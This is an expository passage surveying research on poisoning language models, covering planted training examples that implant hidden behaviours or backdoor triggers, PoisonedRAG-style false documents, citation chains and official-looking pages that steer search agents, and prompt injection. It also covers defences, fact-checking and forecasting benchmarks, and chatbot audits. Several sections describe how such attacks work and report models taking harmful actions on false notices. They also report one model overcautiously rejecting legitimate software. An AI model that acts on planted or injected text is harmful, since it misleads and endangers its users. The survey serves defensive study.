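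Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the planted lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German mostly to the task, and because ordinary questions are not number tasks, the effect doesn't show. The clean lists rule out the task, which leaves the name. The fraction of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation with Michael is

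L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constant a measures how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task, and c measures how hard it is to link the trait to the name. With 5,000 planted examples and the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

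The experiments mostly agreed with the formula. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, and so did removing the names from all the examples. Clean data could not make up for too little poison, since Qwen needed about 500 planted lists even among 100,000 clean ones. But the formula does not explain why a smaller model, Gemma, learned to answer in German from 50,000 planted lists with no clean data.

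The effect also occurs with bird names. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on 600 examples in which someone named Michael asked for the name of a bird and received an American name no longer in use. The model then answered Michael's general questions in the manner of the 19th century 8% of the time. When the training data also included 20,000 requests from other people, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 72%.

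These experiments planted habits of speech and behavior rather than false beliefs. All the language models were small, and they were fine-tuned rather than pretrained from scratch. The experiments still show that filtering documents by their content does not always work. An obsolete bird name and a list of numbers contain nothing false, and a developer who tested either planted dataset on its own would have found little or no effect.

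### Filters and other defences

In Graf and colleagues' study, the filters kept only 5.5% of the pages whose planted comments had survived text extraction, but they also kept only 7.2% of the pages with their original comments. The high removal rate is therefore not evidence that the filters recognise lies. They select whole pages by length, language and general quality, and by those measures a false sentence on a well-written page looks much like a true one.

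Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of planted claims survived with their meaning intact. Rewriting therefore helps most when the poisoned text looks unlike ordinary writing. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page over time. They did not measure how well any of these would work.

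Other defences try to repair a model that has already been poisoned. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch languages, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. Churina and colleagues restored up to 56.8% of the answers that poisoning had flipped by copying internal activations from an unpoisoned version of the model. This helps researchers find where in the network a change occurred, but a developer who still has a clean version could use it instead.

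Slocum and colleagues told fine-tuned models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles, but this only slightly reduced the models' acceptance of the false claims. Probes of the models' activations could separate claims that contradict basic knowledge from genuine facts. Plausible false claims resembled genuine facts much more closely, so probing works best on the false claims that a human reader would also catch most easily.

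Labelling training text by source is the defence that follows most directly from the experiments on learned trust, and it would let developers find and remove a site's pages later. But Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising source tags, because a tag that appears only on poisoned examples can become a trigger. They left testing this proposal to future work. A label might confine a bad source's influence to prompts that carry it, which is useful as long as attackers cannot put the same label in a prompt.

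## Experiments with poisoned search results and document stores

An attacker who poisons training data has to wait until a developer collects the text and trains a model on it. Poisoning the documents that a model looks up while answering a question is quicker, and the poisoned documents compete with far fewer unpoisoned ones.

### From a question to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a store of documents for texts related to the question, ranks them, and gives the top few to a language model. The model writes an answer based on those texts.

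Many systems search by meaning instead of matching words. A neural network turns the question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for every text in the store. To score a text, the system multiplies its numbers by the question's numbers, position by position, and adds up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), a text at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a text at (1, 0) scores 0.6. The model usually receives only the five or ten highest-scoring texts.

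A chatbot with web access uses a search engine to find and rank pages. It receives the title, address and a short extract of each result, and it can open pages or search again before it answers.

Either way, a planted text competes only with the few documents that reach the model for one question.

### Five texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose 100 questions from each of three standard question sets and picked a wrong answer to each question. They then planted five texts per question in document stores that held millions.

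Each planted text began by repeating the question, so that it would closely match the question in a search. The rest was a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supported the wrong answer. For the question of who runs OpenAI, the passage stated that Tim Cook had left Apple to become OpenAI's chief executive. The researchers didn't need access to the stored texts, the search system or the model that answered the question.

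| Question set | Texts in the store | Planted share of the store | Planted share of the top five | Wrong answer given by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 0.00019% | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 0.00010% | 100% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 0.00006% | 89% | 92% |

Both parts of the text contributed to the attack's success. On Natural Questions, texts containing only the question filled the top five places but produced the wrong answer 3% of the time. Texts containing only the false passage took about half of those places and produced the wrong answer 69% of the time.

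Simple countermeasures had little effect on the attack: rewording the question before searching lowered its success rate by 6 to 12 percentage points, and deleting duplicate texts made no difference. The rate fell when the system fetched more than five texts, because the extra ones had not been planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber the fetched texts that contain the correct answer. The models in the original experiment are old, but researchers still use the attack. *GuardRAG* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, tests the attack on models up to GPT-5.

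### What makes a document convincing

To change a model's answer, a planted document has to reach the model, and the model then has to rely on it. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which paragraph its answer agreed with.

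They then edited the "yes" paragraphs. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone made no difference or made the paragraph less convincing. Adding a line at the start stating that the text was about the question made the paragraph considerably more convincing. Putting the question at the start of a planted text may therefore both help get the text into the top five and make the model more likely to follow it.

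Relevance is a reasonable cue when everyone is honest, since a page about the question is more likely to answer it. But anyone can make a page seem more relevant by adding a sentence. References would not be much safer, because a liar can invent those too. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models they tested could not have judged the source even if they were capable of it.

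Later models prefer institutions to individuals when a prompt names the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that they also preferred governments to newspapers. Source labels, if accurate, are better cues than similarity to the question.

### Newer models and false search results

In the early experiments, models could answer many of the questions from memory, which helped protect them from false search results. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, removed that protection by generating four artificial webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, and dropping questions that GPT-5 could usually answer without searching. Agents could search and read almost without limit. For each question, the researchers compared ordinary search results with results that had one false article at the top of the first search.

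| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 18% |
| o3 | 48% | 17% |
| o1 | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 4% |

GPT-5 searched and read about as much in both conditions, averaging 6.5 and 6.6 actions per question. The models also stayed highly confident when they were wrong. People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, so the other articles contained enough evidence to answer correctly. However, the human sample was small and covered only one of the four webs.

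Part of the drop in the models' performance may come from the test's design. The researchers spread each true answer over several articles but wrote the false article specifically for the question's topic, so it may have been the easiest one to answer from. Even so, a single false article greatly reduced performance even though accurate articles outnumbered it.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 more recent models on real Google results. They saved the results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology and replaced one or three of the top results with pages promoting a particular product or service. If an agent searched for something unrelated to the saved results, it got live results. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended the promoted product or service.

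One kind of attack used a single page that looked as if it came from an official institution. Another used three apparently unconnected pages that agreed with each other. In a third, a review cited an official-looking page, and a forum post cited both.

| Model | All attacks | One official-looking page | Three agreeing pages | Chain of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
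| GPT-5.4-mini | 1% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9% | 11% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 18% | 52% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26% | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 27% | 73% | 66% |

(The figures for all attacks include pages with hidden text and misleading search extracts, which rarely worked.)

The chain was the most effective attack, averaging 37% across all 13 models, compared with 25% for three agreeing pages. A receiver who allowed for copying would treat the chain as little more than one source, since both later pages rely on the original.

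Chen and colleagues also varied the number of false pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two different pages and 77% with three. Repeating the same official-looking page had almost no effect, so the increase apparently came from agreement between pages with different names. An attacker can produce such pages almost as easily as copies of one page.

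The position of the false pages in the search results made no significant difference. Shah and Ozgur suggest that their own results arose because agents rely too heavily on whatever ranks first, which does not fit this finding. But they did not test lower positions, and the two experiments used different models.

When a chain of citations failed to get the product recommended, the answer still moved noticeably towards what the attacker wanted in 15% of cases. Chen and colleagues did not publish their false pages on the open web, so their figures show what happens after such pages rank highly but not how often real campaigns achieve that.

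Recognising false material does not always stop an agent from using it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) collected 5,933 pieces of misleading information that several models had consistently classified as such. Research agents, which search at length and write reports, could still adopt the false conclusions after limited exposure to this material. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested a wider range of harms from unreliable pages. Its attacks on agents using GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 90.5% of the time on one set of cases and 76.4% on another.

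### False claims and hidden instructions

Planted documents can also carry prompt injections, which are commands aimed at the model. A model can learn to refuse these because a document retrieved as evidence should not contain commands to the model, but a false claim looks just like a true one. When Chen and colleagues hid each kind of text in otherwise identical pages, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's product in 2% of cases when the pages contained commands and in 18% when they contained false evidence.

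### Letting the documents vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question once for each document, using only that document, and the system then combines the answers. A false document can therefore corrupt only the answer based on it.

Suppose the system fetches ten documents and takes the most common answer. If two are false and the other eight all give the right answer, the system picks the right answer. If six give the same wrong answer, it picks that one instead.

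For multiple-choice questions, the system can guarantee that an attacker who plants k′ documents cannot change the result if, among the answers from the other documents,

votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > k′.

If two of the ten documents are planted, the eight honest ones might give six votes for the right answer, one for a wrong answer and none from the last document. The right answer then leads by 5, and the two planted documents could only bring the runner-up to 3 votes against 6. If six are planted, the four honest ones can produce a lead of at most 4, which is smaller than the six planted votes, so the guarantee can never hold.

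In practice, many honest documents do not answer the question. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, fetched ten Google results for each of about 1,000 questions, and roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the true answer. At that rate, only two or three of eight honest documents would contain it. Two planted documents could then match that number, and the three agreeing pages in the previous experiment could exceed it.

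Free-form answers need a different counting method because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers again using the remaining keywords.

Xiang and colleagues tested this version with a small model, Mistral 7B, on questions about recent news. Without an attack, it answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. With one planted document among ten, they could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions, whatever the document contained. Accuracy under the attacks they tried was higher, at 72%, because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible attack. When five of the ten documents were false, the guaranteed share fell to zero.

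Reading documents separately lowers answer quality more when an answer draws on several of them. For short biographies, the average quality score without an attack fell from 78 to 65 out of 100 with the keyword method, and to 71 with the method that combines the model's word probabilities. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

Models can discuss their answers instead of just voting. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave false passages to some models in a group, then had the group debate a question. When one model out of three was misinformed, debate did no better than a majority vote among models that had seen the same passages but did not talk. When most were misinformed, debate was up to 24 percentage points more accurate than voting. Debate can bring in knowledge and arguments that a vote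 leaves out, but it does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Comparing documents with what the model learned

Wang and colleagues' method, Astute RAG, uses the model's own knowledge alongside the fetched passages. The model first writes a passage about the question from memory, or nothing if it has no reliable information. It then sorts this passage and the fetched ones into groups whose passages agree with each other, with a label showing which came from memory. Finally, it proposes an answer from each group and chooses the one it rates most reliable.

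Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory and the retrieved documents led to conflicting answers, one of them right, on 19% of the questions. Memory was right in 47% of these conflicts and the documents in 53%, so neither deserves automatic trust. Astute RAG chose the right answer in about 80% of them. The table gives overall accuracy on ordinary Google results, with no planted documents.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
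|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 54.5% | 51.3% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 55.5% | 53.7% |
| RobustRAG | 56.5% | 45.6% |
| Astute RAG | 61.7% | 59.2% |

With RobustRAG, Gemini scored low and often refused to answer. Astute RAG improved accuracy with both models and used less than 5% more text than ordinary retrieval.

Wang and colleagues also tested Claude on questions for which every fetched document was unhelpful. Ordinary retrieval scored more than 50 percentage points below memory alone, while Astute RAG scored close to memory alone. A vote among the documents could not have produced that score, because none contained the right answer. But the documents were poor search results, not text written to deceive the model. If an attacker has also poisoned the training data, the model's memory may contain the same errors as the documents.

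### Filtering sources

Removing bad documents before the model reads them would help any of these methods. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) reports that 19% of the results in its adversarial test were planted content when pages were ranked with BM25, a standard method that matches words. Less planted content got through when language models ranked the pages, but this took a lot of computation.

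A system can also restrict itself to a list of trusted sites. This excludes most pages that are easy to plant, but also many legitimate pages about small companies and other obscure subjects. A trusted site can still contain lies, particularly if the public can edit it. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

Another option is to fetch everything and tell the model to be careful. Chen and colleagues told three vulnerable models to examine sources, compare them and look for hidden commands. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31% to 25% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20% to 13% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17% to 6% for MiniMax-M2.7.

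Too much suspicion makes a model less useful. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked models about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. With honest search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases. It accepted none of the invented add-ons that planted pages promoted. GPT-5.4-mini gave useful answers in all ten cases with honest results, but when three planted pages recommended an invented add-on, it gave the command to install the add-on in all ten cases.

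GPT-5.4-mini had resisted nearly every attack in the main experiment, where it rarely searched more than once. Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied mostly on information from its training. That would explain both results, since training may give a model enough information about established products to resist a planted recommendation, but it gives the model nothing to check an unfamiliar add-on's name against.

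## Scored records in fact-checking and forecasting

Researchers who plant false pages know which claims are false because they wrote them. To score a model on real claims, they need answers from another source. Fact-checkers have published verdicts on tens of thousands of claims, and later events settle forecasting questions.

### Looking up a verdict

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 6,137 claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (ridiculous as well as false). Some models could search the web. In one condition, the models also received six summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database, chosen for similarity to the claim. The table shows how often four of the models gave PolitiFact's exact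 rating.

| Model | Alone | Web search | Summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |
| o1 | 42% | not tested | 87% | not tested |

GPT-4o on its own scored below the 31% it would have got by always answering "False". But the scoring was strict, since "Mostly false" counted as an error when PolitiFact had said "False". DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% right when it had to choose only between true and false.

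The summaries helped so much because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the right claim was among the six 98% of the time. The model mainly had to find it and copy the rating. The experiment supports DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that models are limited by their access to the right information. It doesn't support their further conclusion that reasoning is not a limit, because a model that can see the verdict hardly has to reason. Web search was also partly a matter of looking up the verdict, since GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Gemini almost never cited a page and gained nothing from searching.

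The high scores therefore show that models can use a trusted source that has already settled the question. Such a system could catch old falsehoods when people repeat them, but it needs human fact-checkers for new ones. Anyone who could alter the database could also change the system's verdicts.

### Old and new claims

A model may also have memorized a verdict from its training data. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) excluded PolitiFact's pages from the search results when it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This prevented the models from retrieving the verdicts but did not rule out memorization.

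Researchers can instead use claims that fact-checkers examined after the model's training data ends. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu* (2026) found that this doesn't always work, because recent fact-checks often concern older facts. A fact-check published after the training data ends may examine a claim about a historical event or a long-standing policy, which the model can judge from what it learned in training.

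A model's knowledge cutoff is also hard to determine. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) measured it for several models. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.3, but the model's factual accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, even though it reported knowledge of events until early 2023. GPT-5, by contrast, substantially underreported its knowledge. Researchers who relied on GPT-5's reports could therefore mistake a fact from its training data for one it had not seen.

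Questions about the day's news avoid most of these problems. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 such questions a day for two weeks. The models answered 88% correctly on average. Gemini 3 Flash got about one question in 22 wrong, and GPT-5 about one in seven. In 2022, the best systems with retrieval answered about 60% correctly on a similar test.

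That is rapid progress, but the conditions were favourable, according to the study. A model could answer by finding one accurate report. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well models perform when the first reports are wrong, or when someone has published false ones.

### Rating a claim and acting on it

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the credibility, from 1 to 7, of 490 claims that fact-checkers had found false and 466 credible news items.

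| Model | False claims | Credible news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.56 | 5.74 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.67 | 4.76 | 2.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.77 | 5.20 | 2.43 |

On average, the models gave the false claims clearly lower ratings. A two-point gap between averages does not show how many individual claims the models misjudged, because the two groups' ratings could overlap a little or a lot. News items also differ from viral claims in style, which the models could have used to tell them apart. The gaps barely changed when the researchers removed quotations, attributions and politicians' names, so those particular clues do not explain the result.

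The same models were much worse at separating texts written by other models from genuine information, with gaps of 0.4 to 0.6 for the two models tested on both kinds of material. People who checked 150 of the generated texts judged 114 true and found none verifiably false, so the weaker separation is not a failure to spot machine-made falsehoods.

More worryingly, models may act on a text even after giving it a low rating. Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 false notices, such as requests for payments or passwords, and paired each with a legitimate one. Five models rated each notice, then received a user's request to act on it with simulated tools. After rating a false notice 3 or lower, they carried out the harmful action 27% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of the five, had the lowest rate.

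Harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when the models were not asked for the rating first. A model's record of judging claims may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can safely act on them, especially if nobody asks for its judgement beforehand.

### Notes on X

AI fact-checking also has a public record on the social network X. Under X's Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025.

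*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports on a three-month run of an AI fact-checking system. The system searched the web and X before writing, and it published 1,614 notes. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. With "helpful" counted as 100 points, "somewhat helpful" as 50 and "not helpful" as 0, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. The AI notes did best on health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

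Even so, only 13% of the AI notes became public, compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher scores.

AI writers have since become a large part of the system. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single AI writer, run by the Community Notes team, produced 52% of the notes that became public in June 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's feature for drafting notes jointly. An experienced note writer can request an AI draft, and the model revises it after other people rate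 it and suggest changes.

These are impressive results under real conditions, but the ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was true. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree makes it harder for one political camp to push a false note through, but it does not protect against a mistake that both camps believe.

### A million claims

A checker that is right 95% of the time may not be ready to work alone, because when false claims are rare, most of the claims it flags can be true. Suppose it reads a million claims, 1% of which are false. It correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 false claims, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 true ones, or 5%. Only about 16% of its 59,000 flags are on false claims.

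This is Bayes' rule again. The prior odds that a claim is false are 1 to 99, and a flag multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The result depends heavily on how common false claims are:

| Share of claims that are false | Share of flags that are on false claims |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 60% | 97% |

The last row matches the claims in DeVerna and colleagues' test, since PolitiFact had rated 60% of them mostly false or worse. Fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful, so an automated checker that does well on their archives could still give users far too many false alarms if it read everything people post. X's system reduces this problem by giving AI writers posts that users have already questioned.

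### What abstaining buys

A checker can also avoid false alarms by not judging claims when its confidence is low. Suppose it is 95% accurate overall, but 99% accurate on the 80% of claims where it is most confident and 79% accurate on the rest. If it judges only the first group, half of its flags are right. A checker with the same overall accuracy could instead be 99.9% accurate on the half of claims where it is most confident and 90.1% accurate on the other half.

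| Claims judged | Flags | Flags on false claims | False claims passed as true | False claims left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59,000 | 16% | 500 | 0 |
| Surest 80% | 15,840 | 50% | 80 | 2,000 |
| Surest 50% | 5,490 | 91% | 5 | 5,000 |

Abstaining makes each flag far more trustworthy, but it leaves the undecided claims for someone else to handle. In the last row, 500,000 claims are undecided, including half of all the false ones.

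The table assumes that the checker's confidence separates its easy cases from its hard ones. Models vary a lot in this ability, which is called discrimination. In the test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on nearly everything, so its stated confidence could not separate easy claims from hard ones. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, the models could answer "not enough information", but they often gave a verdict when the relevant summary was missing and sometimes abstained when it was there. The table also assumes that false claims are equally common in each group, but a skilled liar will try to write claims that the checker confidently accepts.

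X gives AI writers a reason to abstain by tying the number of new notes they may publish each day to their hit rate. The hit rate is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total, including notes without a clear result. A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10% and may publish 50 new notes a day. At 20%, it may publish 500. This scoring rule resembles the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. In response to the rule, Miller and colleagues' system declines to write when it finds no adequate source, rejects weak drafts and deletes notes whose early ratings are poor.

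Caution has a larger downside when a model carries out tasks. Kanaan and colleagues found that a simple warning about misinformation cut the share of false notices on which Gemini 3.6 Flash took harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut the share of legitimate requests it completed from 89% to 48%. If 10 of 1,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent about two harmful actions and block about 400 legitimate ones. That might be worthwhile for large bank transfers, but hardly for calendar entries.

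### Events that haven't happened yet

In ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems give probabilities for future events. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that this carries no risk of contaminated training data, since the events haven't happened yet. A model tested on old fact-checks may have memorised them. ForecastBench also scores forecasts against the events themselves, whereas a fact-checking score measures agreement with a fact-checker.

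The test uses two kinds of questions. A program uses databases to generate the dataset questions, such as whether a share price or an economic statistic will rise. Market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or predict events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Several systems were statistically level with them. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

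The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

### Humans from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected a week later in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, while AI systems kept improving and answered newer questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone with little chance to update, although they normally do better in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Its results do not appear to be public as of early December.

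Contests against current human forecasts also suggest that bots and human forecasters perform at close to the same level. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports on a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. A positive score means the bots did better.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
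| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Humans still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, which fell to −12.1 with all 274 bots, so the good result applies to the best systems and not to AI forecasters in general.

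In the summer Metaculus Cup, a separate public contest, bots held five of the top ten places in late August, including first (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes one of the bots.

AI forecasters that match the best humans can also share their mistakes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did in November. Errors in the same direction every year suggest a shared bias, though a single miss would be weak evidence because 5% events do happen. Alexander also reports that AI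 forecasters remain weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy.

### Forecasters who can see the price

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which is a good forecast, so a system could score well by copying it. Good Judgment cited an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

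Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, worked out what copying would earn. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50. The following figures are for market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
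| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Market price shown to forecasters, ten days older | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

The benchmark's own models improved greatly when given the price, but they would have done even better by copying it. They clearly gave too little weight to a reliable source.

Dominus then tested 527 entrants separately. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, with several hundred entrants, some will look good by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster with the same worry about testing new AI systems every two weeks.

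Dominus describes this as failing to beat the price the entrants were shown. The comparison was slightly harder than that, because ForecastBench measures everyone against the newer price from the day forecasts were due. Even against the older price, about three quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no better than an entrant that copied that price.

Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market. Dominus considers the uncorrected test fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start. The institute chose Cassi because it had the best score on much the same data, so its selection may have been partly due to luck.

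### Testing on the past

Waiting for events takes months, so developers also run backtests. They ask about events that have already happened and try to hide everything published after the forecast date. The answer can still leak if, for instance, someone has updated an old page without changing its date.

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) used four safeguards against leaks. The search engine filtered pages by date, a language model checked the search results for leaks, the data tools returned no data from after the forecast date, and the system blocked sites that reported the outcomes. A later audit put the remaining leakage at 1.5%.

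On 200 market questions, Murphy's system had an index of 85.2, compared with 81.5 for the market price, a statistically significant difference. Cassi's system and three others were indistinguishable from the price. Leaks probably don't explain all of Murphy's lead. A version that could look up many of the answers on the present-day web scored about 91, compared with 84 for a similar version with the safeguards, so leaks would have had to affect a large share of the questions to add 3.7 points. A live test would still be more convincing, because a developer who knows how past questions turned out can choose a design that happens to suit those questions.

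The backtest also shows that AI forecasters can do more than copy prices. Without seeing the price, Murphy's system scored 77.1 on market questions, although its searches may have turned up other people's forecasts. With neither the price nor web search, it scored 68.7.

In a Financial Times comparison, an AI system did as well as the market at forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment reports that the system's explanations listed market trackers as a main source, and that superforecasters did better than both the system and the market.

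### How much deception forecasters face

Models do better when they can search, which is evidence that they can learn more truth than error from ordinary web pages. These systems read a lot of untrusted text. In a trial described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one system took five minutes to estimate the chance of halving the rate of common colds by 2040, and cited 212 sources.

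But few of those sources were trying to fool a forecaster. Economic statistics and share prices, which supply many dataset questions, are hard for an outsider to fake. On about half of the market questions, the price was at most 5% or at least 95%, which left little doubt for a liar to exploit. Questions about wars and negotiations do involve bluffing and propaganda, but many independent reporters usually cover the same events, and the contests do not score those questions separately for resistance to lies.

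Betting money could give people a reason to distort the information that forecasters use. Astral Codex Ten mentions bettors who threatened journalists to stop them from publishing information that would have made the bettors lose. A bettor could also publish false reports or trade heavily to move a price, which would shift the forecasts of any system that relied on it. A high score earned when prices had not been manipulated would not reveal that weakness. Researchers could test for it by giving a forecasting system planted reports or altered prices and measuring how much its accuracy fell.

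Forecasting contests also have to choose questions that someone can settle, such as whether a minister will be charged with bribery by June. Whether the minister took the bribe may never be settled, and a forecaster could predict the charge correctly from the politics of the case without knowing whether the accusation was true.

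## Audits of deployed chatbots and AI search

Chatbot auditors focus on deception, which is mostly absent from forecasting contests. They collect false claims circulating online, ask commercial products about them, and count how many answers repeat the falsehood.

### NewsGuard's series

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and catalogues false claims, has run such audits since 2024. According to the methodology page of its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims for each edition and test every chatbot with three prompts per claim, or 30 in total. The "innocent user" prompt is neutral, the "leading" prompt assumes the claim is true, and the "malign actor" prompt is meant to elicit misinformation. The analysts class each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the claim with only a word of caution counts as misinformation.

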